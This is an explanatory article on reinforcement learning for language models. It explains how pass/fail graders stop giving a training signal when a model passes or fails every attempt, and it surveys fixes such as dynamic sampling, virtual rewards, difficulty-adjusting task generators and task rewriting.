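# Training AI on tasks that experts could never finish: open-ended scores and fixed pass marks

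## Training on graded tasks and what saturation means

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes whatever earned a high score more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use it after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing. Reinforcement learning builds on that general knowledge to make the model better at particular kinds of work, at first mathematics and programming, and more recently office work such as filling in spreadsheets or filing expense reports.

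Training on graded tasks requires tasks of the right difficulty, and tasks become too easy as models improve. If a model fails or passes every attempt at a task, training has no better attempt to favour over a worse one. One solution is to build tasks on which skilled people can make progress but never reach the best possible result, and to score the quality of each attempt on a scale with no maximum.

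### One round of training

A task consists of an instruction to the model and a grader that judges the result. Barber and Denain, who surveyed the task-making business for the research organisation Epoch AI, also include the environment. This consists of the actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the files and programs those actions affect. Most graders are automatic. Some run tests on a program, and others are language models that mark the work against written criteria.

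Suppose a coding task asks for a program that reads a file of a million purchases and lists the hundred customers who spent the most. The grader runs the program on a hidden file, compares its list with the correct one and times the run. A program passes if its list is right and it finishes in under one second. The one-second limit is a pass mark, a fixed threshold that separates a pass from a fail.

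The model now makes several attempts. Each attempt, which research papers call a rollout, runs from reading the instruction to submitting a program. Attempts differ because a language model picks each successive fragment of text partly at random. Suppose the model makes eight attempts. Two programs print the wrong list, three print the right list but take 1.4, 2 and 6.5 seconds, and three print the right list in 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 seconds. The grader gives the last three a 1 and the other five a 0. The pass rate, the share of the model's attempts at the task that pass, is three in eight, or about 38%.

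Training then changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, so that the choices in the three passing programs become somewhat more likely and those in the other five somewhat less likely. The attempts at one task that a single update compares are called a group. An attempt's advantage is how much better or worse it scored than its group. The advantage determines whether the update makes that attempt's choices more or less likely, and by how much. Most of the experiments below use an algorithm that works this way, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

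Nobody has to show the model a good program. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by rewarding it only for correct final answers and for following a set answer format. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. According to the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the run took 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question.

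### The two ends of the pass rate

Some weeks later, the improved model attempts the purchases task again. All eight programs print the right list, in times from 0.08 to 0.9 seconds, and each gets a 1. The fastest is eleven times as fast as the slowest, but no attempt scored above the group's average, so the update doesn't reinforce any of them. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a group reward-saturated when all its attempts receive the same maximum reward.

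The same thing happens when every attempt fails. A weaker model might write eight correct programs that take between 1.4 and 40 seconds, and the grader would give all eight a 0. The learning signal comes from differences in reward between attempts, which determine what training reinforces. There are no such differences at a pass rate of 0%, just as there are none at 100%.

Early in training, models tend to have pass rates at or near zero. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, give this as a reason to train on examples of human work first, so that the model earns some reward from the start. One founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed pointed out that a task with a pass rate of zero may be impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer.

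When training works, a model's pass rate on its training tasks rises toward 100%. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, had a small reasoning model attempt each of about 7,500 problems in a standard mathematics training set 128 times. It never failed on 2,455 of them and failed between one and seven times on another 2,147. They then trained one copy of the model on those 2,147 nearly solved problems and another on the same number of problems that it solved about half the time. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose by only 0.1 points for the first copy, which is very little for a training run, and by 3.4 for the second. The half-solved problems came from a different and harder collection, so the pass rate may not account for the whole gap.

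Scores can drift towards the top within one training run. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses grades that a program can check. In one experiment, a model went through a mathematics training set twenty times, and the share of the training weight on problems it already solved almost every time rose from 16.0% to 64.3%.

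Suppose the grader instead has no one-second limit and gives higher grades for shorter running times, so that 0.08 seconds earns more than 0.09, and 1.4 seconds more than 40. This is an open-ended score, meaning that the grade keeps rising with the quality of the result, past any human reference. The eight fast programs now receive different grades, and so do the eight slow ones. Correctness is still pass-or-fail, because otherwise the easiest way to get a high grade would be to write a program that prints nothing. Eight wrong programs therefore teach the model nothing under either grader.

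An open-ended score can separate attempts only if the measurement is finer than the differences between them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model at Meta on programming-contest problems. When they rewarded correctness alone, 43.5% of its programs were correct, but only 18.0% were both correct and faster than half of the human solutions. Adding running time to the reward, with the same tests, raised the second figure to 18.9% at best. The original tests ran for less than a tenth of a second on average, so small disturbances could hide real differences in speed. When the researchers re-timed unchanged code on the machines that were also doing the training, its rank among human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average. With longer tests, separate machines for timing and a redesigned reward,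 the share of programs that were both correct and faster than half of the human solutions reached 31.3%.

In the same experiments, when Chambon and colleagues kept a pass mark for speed, around 40 to 50% of groups at the start of one run had identical rewards, mostly because every attempt had failed.

### Saturated benchmarks and saturated training tasks

People use the word "saturation" for two different things, which are easy to confuse because benchmarks and training tasks are so alike. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Niederman, Yang and Erdil explain in *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code* that a benchmark item has the same parts as a training task (a prompt, an environment and a grader) but is used differently. Researchers and customers read the grades from a benchmark, while a training algorithm uses the grades from a training task to change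 the model's weights.

A benchmark saturates when it stops separating models, while a training task saturates when it stops separating attempts by one model. A task can be saturated in one sense and not the other. Suppose model A always passes the purchases task and model B never does. The task separates the two models perfectly as a benchmark item, but neither can learn from it in training because all of a model's attempts get the same result. Now suppose two other models each pass half the time. The task cannot rank them, but either model could learn from it because every group of attempts is likely to contain both passes and fails.

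In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure a benchmark's saturation by how close the leading models' scores are. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the gap's standard error, the amount it would typically vary by chance. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the leading models bunch together. They count an index of 0.7 or more as high, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 reached that level.

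That count depends heavily on how the error is calculated. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers calculated the error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as one with 100. When they used the full number instead, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The index also measures only how closely the leading models' scores bunch together, not how high they are. Scores can bunch at a low level when a test is too hard or too noisy for all the leading models. Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation, which is roughly the benchmark equivalent of a 0% pass rate, and reserve "saturation" for bunching near the ceiling.

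Benchmark makers respond to saturation by replacing their tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, issued a new version of its main index in October, nine months after the previous major one. It added two tests, dropped three and revised three others, in one case by removing saturated questions. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for the evaluation group METR that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). People can no longer use a saturated benchmark to compare models. When a training task saturates, the developer loses the use of the task and wastes any computing time spent attempting it.

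### What a worn-out task costs

Barber and Denain gathered prices from 18 people at AI developers and at the companies that sell them training tasks. Several agreed that a typical task costs $200 to $2,000. A figure of $20,000 came up only rarely, for especially complex software engineering. The environment can cost extra. SemiAnalysis, an AI industry research firm, puts a replica of a website at about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product like Slack, the workplace messaging service. One replica may serve hundreds of tasks. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and a buyer who wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much.

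For the computing, Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 per task during training, from Mechanize, a company that makes training tasks. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) published this figure in August 2025 in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, as a forecast for a year ahead. They assumed that each time a training run used a task, it would make 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens (fragments of text) each, at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per use, or $2,400 for five uses over the task's lifetime. The attempts they were seeing at the time averaged about 100,000 tokens, which would make the lifetime cost just under $500.

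The estimate is probably somewhat high. Erdil and colleagues took the group size of 64 from DeepSeek-R1, but *DeepSeek-R1* lists 16, which would cut the total to $600. The $15 was the price customers paid for output from Grok 4, a commercial model, so it measures what the computing could have earned rather than what it cost to run. Mechanize also has a commercial interest in concluding that developers should pay more for each task. For comparison, the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run cost $202,000 at rental prices. Spread over 10,400 updates of 32 questions each, that comes to about 60 cents for a group of 16 attempts. The model answered those questions in one stretch of writing, without tools, while an agent that works on a software project for hours generates far more text. The gap between 60 cents and $480 comes mostly from the length of the attempts and the price assigned to the computing.

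Whatever the right figure is, a group of attempts costs as much to generate when they all get the same grade as when their grades differ. Unless the developer can predict the pass rate beforehand, it finds out that the grades are all the same only after paying for the attempts. On the Mechanize forecast, it would spend $480 on a group of attempts that produces no update to the model.

Saturation also costs money, because a pass/fail task is useful only while the model sometimes passes it and sometimes fails. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3% before they would use a task, and one suggested discarding it at around 70%. A task that cost $2,000 has to justify its price between those pass rates, and the better the training works, the sooner that period ends. At the usual prices, replacing a thousand saturated tasks costs between $200,000 and $2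 million.

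## Why a pass/fail task teaches nothing at 0% or 100%

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward before using it, so when all the rewards in a group are equal, every result is zero.

### How GRPO computes the advantage

*DAPO* (2025), by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, gives the advantage of an attempt as

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

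The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their average. For pass/fail grades, it is the square root of the product of the pass rate and the failure rate.

In the purchases example, three of the eight programs passed, so the average reward was 0.375 and the standard deviation was √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. Each passing program therefore had an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and each failing program had an advantage of (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. The eight advantages add up to zero, as they always do in GRPO.

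If all eight programs pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the standard deviation is zero. Training software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is 0.

The standard deviation also determines how much a mixed group, one with both passes and failures, changes the model. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that the update from a pass/fail group is the group's standard deviation multiplied by a direction that points away from the failing attempts and toward the passing ones. With eight attempts, the standard deviation is 0.5 for four passes, 0.48 for three, 0.33 for one, and 0 for none or eight.

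The proof leaves out some standard additions to GRPO, such as a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of the model. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that this penalty can still change the weights when every advantage is zero. But it only pulls the model back toward the reference version, so the model learns nothing about the task from it.

### How often all the attempts agree

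A pass/fail reward with pass rate p has a variance of p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, about 0.02 at 2% or 98%, and zero at 0% and 100%.

Now take a group of G attempts that don't influence each other. The chance that they all pass is p multiplied by itself G times, or p^G, and the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^G. The chance of a uniform group, in which every attempt gets the same grade, is therefore

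p^G + (1 − p)^G

With 16 attempts and a pass rate of 2%, this is 0.02^16 + 0.98^16. The first term is negligible and the second is 0.72, so about 72% of groups are wasted. At 50%, only one group in about 33,000 is uniform. The share of uniform groups at other pass rates and group sizes is as follows:

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0% |
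| 25% or 75% | 10% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 2% or 98% | 85% | 72% | 27% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0% or 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The share of wasted groups stays small until the pass rate is high, then grows quickly. With groups of 16, it is 0.3% at a pass rate of 70%, 3% at 80%, 19% at 90% and 44% at 95%. So wasted groups cannot be why one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding tasks at around 70%.

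Larger groups are less likely to be all passes or all failures, but they take more compute to generate. Bay and Yearick calculated how many attempts a group needs for its average update to reach 95% of the size it would have in a very large group. A task with a 50% pass rate needs 11 attempts, one with a 5% pass rate needs 69, and no number is enough when the pass rate is exactly 0% or 100%.

The average pass rate of a task set is a poor guide to how many groups of attempts are wasted. If a model always passes half of the tasks and always fails the other half, its average pass rate is 50%, but every group is uniform, meaning that its attempts all pass or all fail. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that for a given average, any spread in pass rates can only increase the share of uniform groups. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model on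 GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with four attempts per group. The model's initial accuracy was about 25%. If its chance of passing had been the same on every problem, 32% of groups would have been uniform. In one training run, 69% were uniform, with all four attempts failing in 55% of groups and all four passing in 14.5%.

Bay and Yearick made a similar calculation for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that a model from Meta had attempted 64 times each. They found that 44% of groups of 8 attempts, 32% of groups of 16 and 17% of groups of 64 would be uniform. The model had failed every attempt at 4.0% of the problems and passed every attempt at another 7.2%.

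### Waste in real training runs

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, calls the loss of signal in uniform groups "advantage collapse". The experiments covered six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained on 500 medium-difficulty mathematics problems in groups of eight attempts at the same problem. On average, 45% of groups were uniform for the smallest model and 28% for the largest.

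Across 245 training runs, the share of uniform groups in the first 100 updates accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. This doesn't show that collapse caused the poor results, because the runs used models of different sizes. The larger models generally had fewer uniform groups, and larger models tend to score higher anyway.

The share of uniform groups can also change a lot within a run. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 30% to 99% of the groups in a batch were uniform, depending on the experiment and the stage of training. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share rose as the model mastered more of its problems. With an eight-billion-parameter model and a harder problem set, nearly all groups were uniform at the start, mostly because the model failed every attempt, and the share later fell.

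Researchers disagree about how much harm uniform groups do. *Beyond Variance* (2026) describes them as frequent but not harmful, because the update skips them. They don't push the model in a wrong direction, but *DAPO* points out that updates become noisier when fewer groups contribute. The skipped attempts also take time to generate. In Le and colleagues' preliminary tests, generating attempts took up about half of each training step.

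### What differs between 0% and 100%

The formula treats the two ends alike, but they leave a developer in different positions.

At 0%, nobody can tell from the grades whether the task is hard or broken. If the hidden answer file in the purchases task lists the wrong customers, every correct program fails, and the grades look the same as they would if the model were too weak for the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training runs, describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 updates because the task was far beyond the model.

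Even when every attempt in a group fails, the model's pass rate may be above zero. As the table shows, a model that passes 2% of the time will usually fail all 16 attempts in a group. Pass rates can easily be this low on long tasks. If a task takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes all of them in about 0.5% of attempts. At that rate, it would take about 13 groups of 16 attempts, on average, to get one that contained a pass.

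At 100%, the developer at least knows that a model can satisfy the grader. If the grader is sound, the model has learned the skill the task was meant to teach. But the attempts may still differ in quality, as the eight fast programs did.

Grading errors also matter more as a task saturates. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) considers a grader that reverses 2% of its verdicts at random. If a model makes eight correct attempts, there is a 15% chance that the grader marks at least one as a failure. If it marks exactly one as a failure, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.47 and the other seven get +0.35 each. Training then discourages the correct attempt as strongly as it would a real mistake. Once the model never fails, all the remaining training signal comes from grading errors.

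### Dropping uniform groups and sampling again

*DAPO* introduced a widely used fix called dynamic sampling. The training software draws a batch of questions, generates 16 attempts at each, and discards every question whose attempts are all right or all wrong. It repeats this until it has 512 questions with mixed results, then updates the model.

In *DAPO*, this was the last of several changes to the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, and it raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 42 to 50. The extra attempts added little training time, because the model needed fewer updates and the time for each batch depended mostly on its longest attempts.

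Dynamic sampling needs many more attempts when most tasks are too hard. For Le and colleagues' larger model, only about 2% of the groups in a batch were mixed at first, so the software had to generate about fifty times as many attempts to fill a batch with mixed groups. Over the whole run, dynamic sampling used 5.3 times as many attempts as plain GRPO for the same number of updates. Accuracy averaged over six mathematics tests was 49.6%, against 49.9% for plain GRPO. In a second run, they limited dynamic sampling to 1.5 times as many attempts as plain GRPO. This was enough for only 32 updates instead of 1,056, and accuracy was 35.1%. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also found that dynamic sampling required more computation without improving accuracy.

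Dynamic sampling makes better use of updates, but it produces no new information about the tasks it discards. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it tends to leave out hard tasks, which are often the ones the model most needs to learn. *Reinforce-Ada* varies the number of attempts per task, so that a task with a low pass rate has a better chance of producing a mixed group. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) makes the attempts within a group more varied, which also reduces the number of uniform groups. Both can help with a task that the model passes 2% of the time, but neither can produce a mixed group at 0% or 100%. Developers can also avoid some of the waste by selecting tasks by pass rate before training.

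### Adding virtual rewards

GRPO ignores whether the attempts in a uniform group all passed or all failed. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* proposes a way to use this information, called Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization (AVSPO). When too many groups in a batch are uniform, AVSPO adds made-up rewards to those groups before calculating the average and standard deviation. The model doesn't generate any extra text for these rewards.

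Suppose all eight attempts pass and just over half of the groups in the batch are uniform. AVSPO then adds six rewards, evenly spaced from 6/7 down to 1/7. These lower the group's average from 1 to 0.79, and each attempt gets an advantage of +0.73 instead of 0. If all eight fail instead, AVSPO adds six small positive rewards, the largest of which is 0.1, and each attempt gets an advantage of −0.73.

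AVSPO still gives every attempt in a uniform group the same advantage, which acts as a bonus if they all pass and a penalty if they all fail. The fastest program gains no more than the slowest, so AVSPO cannot teach the model to prefer better attempts within that group.

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* reports average gains of about 4 to 6 percentage points over plain GRPO. The share of uniform groups fell from 28–45% to 11–18%. If the lower figures count groups with made-up rewards as mixed, part of that drop follows automatically from adding those rewards.

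The comparison with plain GRPO may also make AVSPO look better than it is, because the training seems to have damaged some of the models' existing skills. All six models scored lower on GSM8K after plain GRPO than before training, and five of the six also scored lower after AVSPO. The 14-billion-parameter model fell from 89.2% to 71.8% with GRPO and to 77.4% with AVSPO. The comparison did not include dynamic sampling.

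### How a flat penalty can help

A model can learn from a penalty that applies equally to every attempt. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains this using a simplified case in which each possible attempt is a single option. Because GRPO's advantages add up to zero, an update doesn't directly change the score of any option the model didn't try. If every attempt in the group gets a penalty instead, probability moves from those attempts to the untried options, mostly to those that were already likely. Some of these may be correct.

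Nie and colleagues proved that, on average, penalising groups in which every attempt failed raises the chance that at least one attempt in a group will pass. The proof requires a pass rate above zero. If the model has no chance of producing a correct attempt, the penalty can only move probability from some wrong attempts to others.

One test of the idea replaced GRPO's advantage with +1 for every pass and −1 for every failure, in both mixed and uniform groups. With groups of four, accuracy on GSM8K reached 73.8%, compared with 28.4% for advantages relative to the group average. With groups of eight, the figures were 85.8% and 81.7%, so the gain fell from 45 percentage points to 4.

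The larger gain came from a setting with very little signal. The run with 69% uniform groups used only four groups per update, which left about 250 mixed groups in the whole run. Doubling the group size recovered most of the lost performance without any change to the advantage.

### Rewarding some parts of an attempt more than others

Le and colleagues' own method, RL-ZVP, also rewards groups of attempts that all pass and penalises groups that all fail, but it adjusts the amount for each token according to that token's entropy. Entropy is high when the model gave similar probabilities to many possible tokens and low when it strongly favoured one. High-entropy tokens get a larger reward in a group of passes and a smaller penalty in a group of failures. The reasoning is that these tokens often mark points where a solution could have gone in several directions, and that the model should remain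 free to explore them.

With the same number of attempts as plain GRPO, RL-ZVP raised average accuracy on the six tests by 2.8 points for the smaller model and 5.2 points for the larger one. It also beat dynamic sampling on average, even when dynamic sampling used several times as many attempts.

Le and colleagues then replaced the entropy weights with a flat +1 or −1 in uniform groups. With the smaller model, this version averaged 46.9% accuracy on three tests, almost the same as plain GRPO's 46.8%, while the full method reached 49.9%. Most of that gap came from a single test with 40 questions. Halving or tripling the rewards and penalties also removed the gain.

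The failure of the flat version is hard to reconcile with the gains reported for AVSPO, which also gives every attempt in a uniform group the same advantage. The experiments used different models, problems and advantage sizes, so we can't tell from them whether flat rewards help at ordinary group sizes.

Entropy lets RL-ZVP distinguish between parts of an attempt, but this information comes from the model, not from the task. RL-ZVP would reinforce a slow program more than a fast one if the model had written the slow one with higher entropy.

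### Finding a signal when every attempt fails

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether more elaborate algorithms could raise a pass rate of zero. The model had to find a path through a network with ten branches, each ten points long. A 1.5-billion-parameter model never succeeded, and plain training left its score at zero.

They then tried three methods that should help when rewards are rare, but all three failed. One estimated the value of each step by having the model continue from it several times and checking how often it succeeded. Another did the same with a separate helper model, and the last encouraged the model to produce varied attempts. The step values came from the same pass/fail grades, so when no continuation succeeded, every step had a value of zero.

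Two helper models that could complete the task 65% and 85% of the time gave non-zero values to about half or more of the steps. The model being trained still didn't learn, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers' behaviour was too different from the model's own. Making half of the training set easier networks, with five branches of five points each, worked without any change to the algorithm.

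Another option is to measure something besides the final result. *TRCA* (2026) scores the individual steps of an attempt against written criteria, so failed attempts can still get different grades. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses the situations an agent reaches along the way. Unlike AVSPO and RL-ZVP, these methods add information about how the attempts went.

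## Keeping pass/fail tasks useful by changing their difficulty

When a model passes every attempt at a task, the developer can replace the task with a harder one. Mathematics teachers similarly give older pupils harder problems but judge their answers by the same standard of correctness. With an endless supply of suitable tasks, a developer could keep the pass mark and the same training algorithm indefinitely. Training could also be very efficient, because the developer could always choose tasks that the model passes about half the time, where updates are largest.

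### Choosing tasks by pass rate

The simplest method is to measure the model's pass rate on a large stock of tasks and train only on those in a useful range. Barber and Denain report that the lower limit can be at least one pass in 64 or 128 attempts, instead of a minimum pass rate of 2 or 3%. This rule is somewhat unreliable, because a model that passes a task 2% of the time still has an 8% chance of failing all 128 attempts. Measuring can also be expensive. At Mechanize's forecast of $7.50 per attempt, which is probably high, 128 attempts would cost $960, about the price of many tasks.

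One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. The model learns nothing from the 0% tasks at first, but it may start to pass them after training on the others. This depends on the tasks sharing skills, which a researcher at one of the newer AI companies also recommended. Prakash and Buvanesh's smaller and larger networks are an example of tasks that share skills.

The model can gain at most another 30 percentage points on a task it passes 70% of the time, compared with 70 points on a task it passes 30% of the time. This is a reason to discard tasks at around 70%, as suggested, even though both tasks produce equally large updates. The 70% threshold is a rule of thumb, and the systems described below use thresholds from 70% to 90%.

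### Generators with a difficulty setting

Filtering uses up tasks, but for some kinds of problem a program can write new ones. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 task generators, each of which produces an almost unlimited number of problems of one kind and grades the answers. The generators have difficulty settings, such as the number of points in a network, the degree of a polynomial or the length of a word.

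One experiment tested whether it helps to raise the difficulty as the model improves. A model with three billion parameters was trained to spell words backwards. In one version, training started with three-letter words, and the words got longer whenever the model's performance over 20 training steps exceeded 70%. In the other, training used words of all lengths from the start. The model that started with short words learned faster and ended up better, even on the longest words. This is encouraging, but the experiment covered only one toy task and one small model.

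Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, tried the idea on a much larger scale. RLVE stands for reinforcement learning with adaptive verifiable environments. They wrote 400 generators, each with difficulty levels numbered from 0 upwards. In the sorting generator, for example, a higher level means a longer list of numbers. The difficulty of each generator follows the model separately:

1. Training starts with problems at level 0.
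2. The software counts how many attempts the model gets right at the highest level in use.
3. Once there are enough attempts to judge, the software adds the next level if at least 90% were right. It then starts a new count.
4. New problems come from all the levels in use with equal probability. When there are more levels than a set limit, the lowest one drops out.

With a limit of four levels, a model that has just reached level 5 would get problems from levels 2 to 5. Level 4 is still useful because, at a pass rate of 90%, about four in five groups of 16 attempts include both passes and failures. There is no highest level, so the difficulty can keep rising as the model improves.

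For this to work, a higher level must be harder. Zeng and colleagues designed the levels so that anyone who can solve the problems at one level can also solve those below it. For example, a model that can sort any list of eleven numbers can sort any list of ten, because it could add a very small number to the list and sort all eleven. The steps between levels also can't be too large. When Stojanovski and colleagues changed their programming tasks from easy to hard settings, OpenAI's o3-mini lost more than 70% of its accuracy.

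Zeng and colleagues compared moving and fixed difficulty by training a seven-billion-parameter model on sorting and on multiplication. With only levels 0 and 1, the share of mixed groups eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. With levels 0 to 100, there were always some mixed groups, but far fewer than with moving difficulty. Moving difficulty also did about as well as a fixed range of 0 to 20, or better, even though the test problems came from that same range.

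A developer could find a good fixed range for one generator by trial and error. This is much harder with hundreds of generators, because level 5 may be easy in one and very hard in another. When Zeng and colleagues trained models on 256 generators at once and adjusted the difficulty during training, the highest level in use after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12 across generators. Using levels 0 to 20 for every generator gave worse results, but that range was a weak baseline, since eight of its 21 levels were higher than any the models had reached with adjusted difficulty.

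The most ambitious test began with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving. It had trained for over 20,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on a fixed set of about 136,000 problems. Training it on the 400 generators for another 1,100 GPU-hours raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing with the old problems instead, for 3,600 GPU-hours, raised the score by only 0.49 points.

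We can't tell from this how much of the gain came from changing the difficulty, because the generators also gave the model new kinds of problem. Variety clearly helped in another experiment, where models trained on 256 generators did better on unfamiliar kinds of problem than models trained on 16, four or one, even though a single generator can produce unlimited problems.

Zeng and colleagues also started from a model not yet trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Training on the generators beat training on DeepMath-103K, a fixed set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, by about two points on the same six tests. Two of those tests were outside mathematics, which gave the more varied generators an advantage.

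### Rewriting tasks during training

Many tasks, such as changing an option in a computer program, have no obvious difficulty setting to lower when an agent keeps failing. In *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model rewrite tasks during training, and tested this on computer use, a text-based game and programming.

The system leaves a task unchanged while the pass rate of the model in training is between 20% and 80%. Outside that range, it collects the steps that a separate grading model has flagged as possible mistakes and gives a summary of them to the rewriting model, with an instruction to make the task easier or harder. The model in training then attempts the new version. A harder version replaces the original only if its pass rate is lower than the original's but still above 20%, and an easier version only if its pass rate is higher than the original's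 but still below 80%.

In one case, a computer-use agent failed every attempt, so the rewriting model added tips about two mistakes. In the text game, a model kept succeeding at a task but spent most of its steps looking for an object. The rewriting model made the task harder by replacing the object with one that appears less often.

Wang and colleagues trained models with and without rewriting, keeping the rest of the system the same:

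| Test | Fixed tasks | Rewritten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use, familiar kinds of task | 49.6% | 52.1% |
| Computer use, unfamiliar kinds of task | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| Text game, familiar kinds of task | 55.6% | 60.2% |
| Text game, unfamiliar kinds of task | 61.8% | 63.6% |
| Programming, LiveBench | 40.0% | 43.2% |
| Programming, LiveCodeBench | 31.7% | 34.1% |
| Programming, CodeContests | 26.5% | 27.3% |

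The gains are consistent but modest. The smallest, on CodeContests, is fewer than two of the 200 test problems. The familiar computer-use tasks seem to be the training tasks, so the gain of 1.3 points on unfamiliar ones is probably a better measure of the improvement. Some of the improvement may be indirect, because rewriting the tasks also made the grading model more accurate, and that model supplied part of the reward.

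Rewriting a task can mean rewriting its grader too. For computer use, the system could make a task easier or harder by adding or removing hints, but a new goal needed a new grading program. Wang and colleagues therefore prepared alternative versions of 47 of the 230 training tasks in advance, along with their graders.

### Tasks that the model cannot yet solve

RLAnything accepts a rewritten task only if the model being trained sometimes passes it. This removes many broken tasks, but it also excludes any task the model cannot yet solve, because such a task might be impossible.

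A generator can avoid this problem by starting with the answer. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a program that picks a function, differentiates it and gives the model the result to integrate. The program already has a correct answer without integrating anything. A program can also make a Sudoku by removing numbers from a completed grid, then check the model's solution against the rules. These problems can be much harder than any the program or its author could solve.

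Zeng and colleagues tried to get leading models to write the generators, but had trouble maintaining quality without human help. It was hard to ensure that the instructions were unambiguous, that the problems were valid and varied, and that the graders could handle answers in unexpected forms. The models also often struggled to come up with problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, so the researchers ended up writing all 400 generators by hand. They describe their attempt to use models as a preliminary exploration, and it dates from 2025, so current models may well do better.

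The rewritten tasks in *RLAnything* were mostly usable. Wang and colleagues gave a stronger model 16 tries at each accepted task, and it passed between 94.2% and 96.7% of the tasks at least once, depending on their type. The remaining 3 to 6% are suspicious because the system accepted a task only if the weaker model in training had passed it at least once. The weaker model may have been lucky, or the graders may have accepted wrong work. The same could be true of some tasks that the stronger model passed.

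Even a task with a perfect grader may be too artificial to teach much. Nobody needs a language model to spell words backwards or to sort numbers without running a program. Zeng and colleagues intended their problems as exercises, like the long multiplication that schools teach to children who have calculators. The benefits of such exercises vary between models. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two three-billion-parameter models on their mathematics generators. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, a Qwen model from Alibaba gained 9.7 points and a Llama model from Meta gained 1.1. Both gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, which is less than the standard error.

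### How quickly fixed task sets wear out

The number of new tasks a developer needs depends on how long the old ones stay useful. Developers rarely publish pass rates on their training tasks, so the best public evidence comes from benchmarks.

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks and found that 42.9% of those released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend with age was not statistically significant, although age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when they analysed all the factors together. The figure for new benchmarks is more worrying for anyone who has to replace saturated tasks, because it means more than two in five were saturated within two years.

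Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer than others of similar age, but this comparison is uncertain because the types of benchmark differed so much in age. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, though only four benchmarks did this, too few to rule out a benefit. Asking for written answers instead of multiple choice didn't help either. The other consistent predictor was size. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this is partly built into the saturation index, whose standard error shrinks as the number of questions grows.

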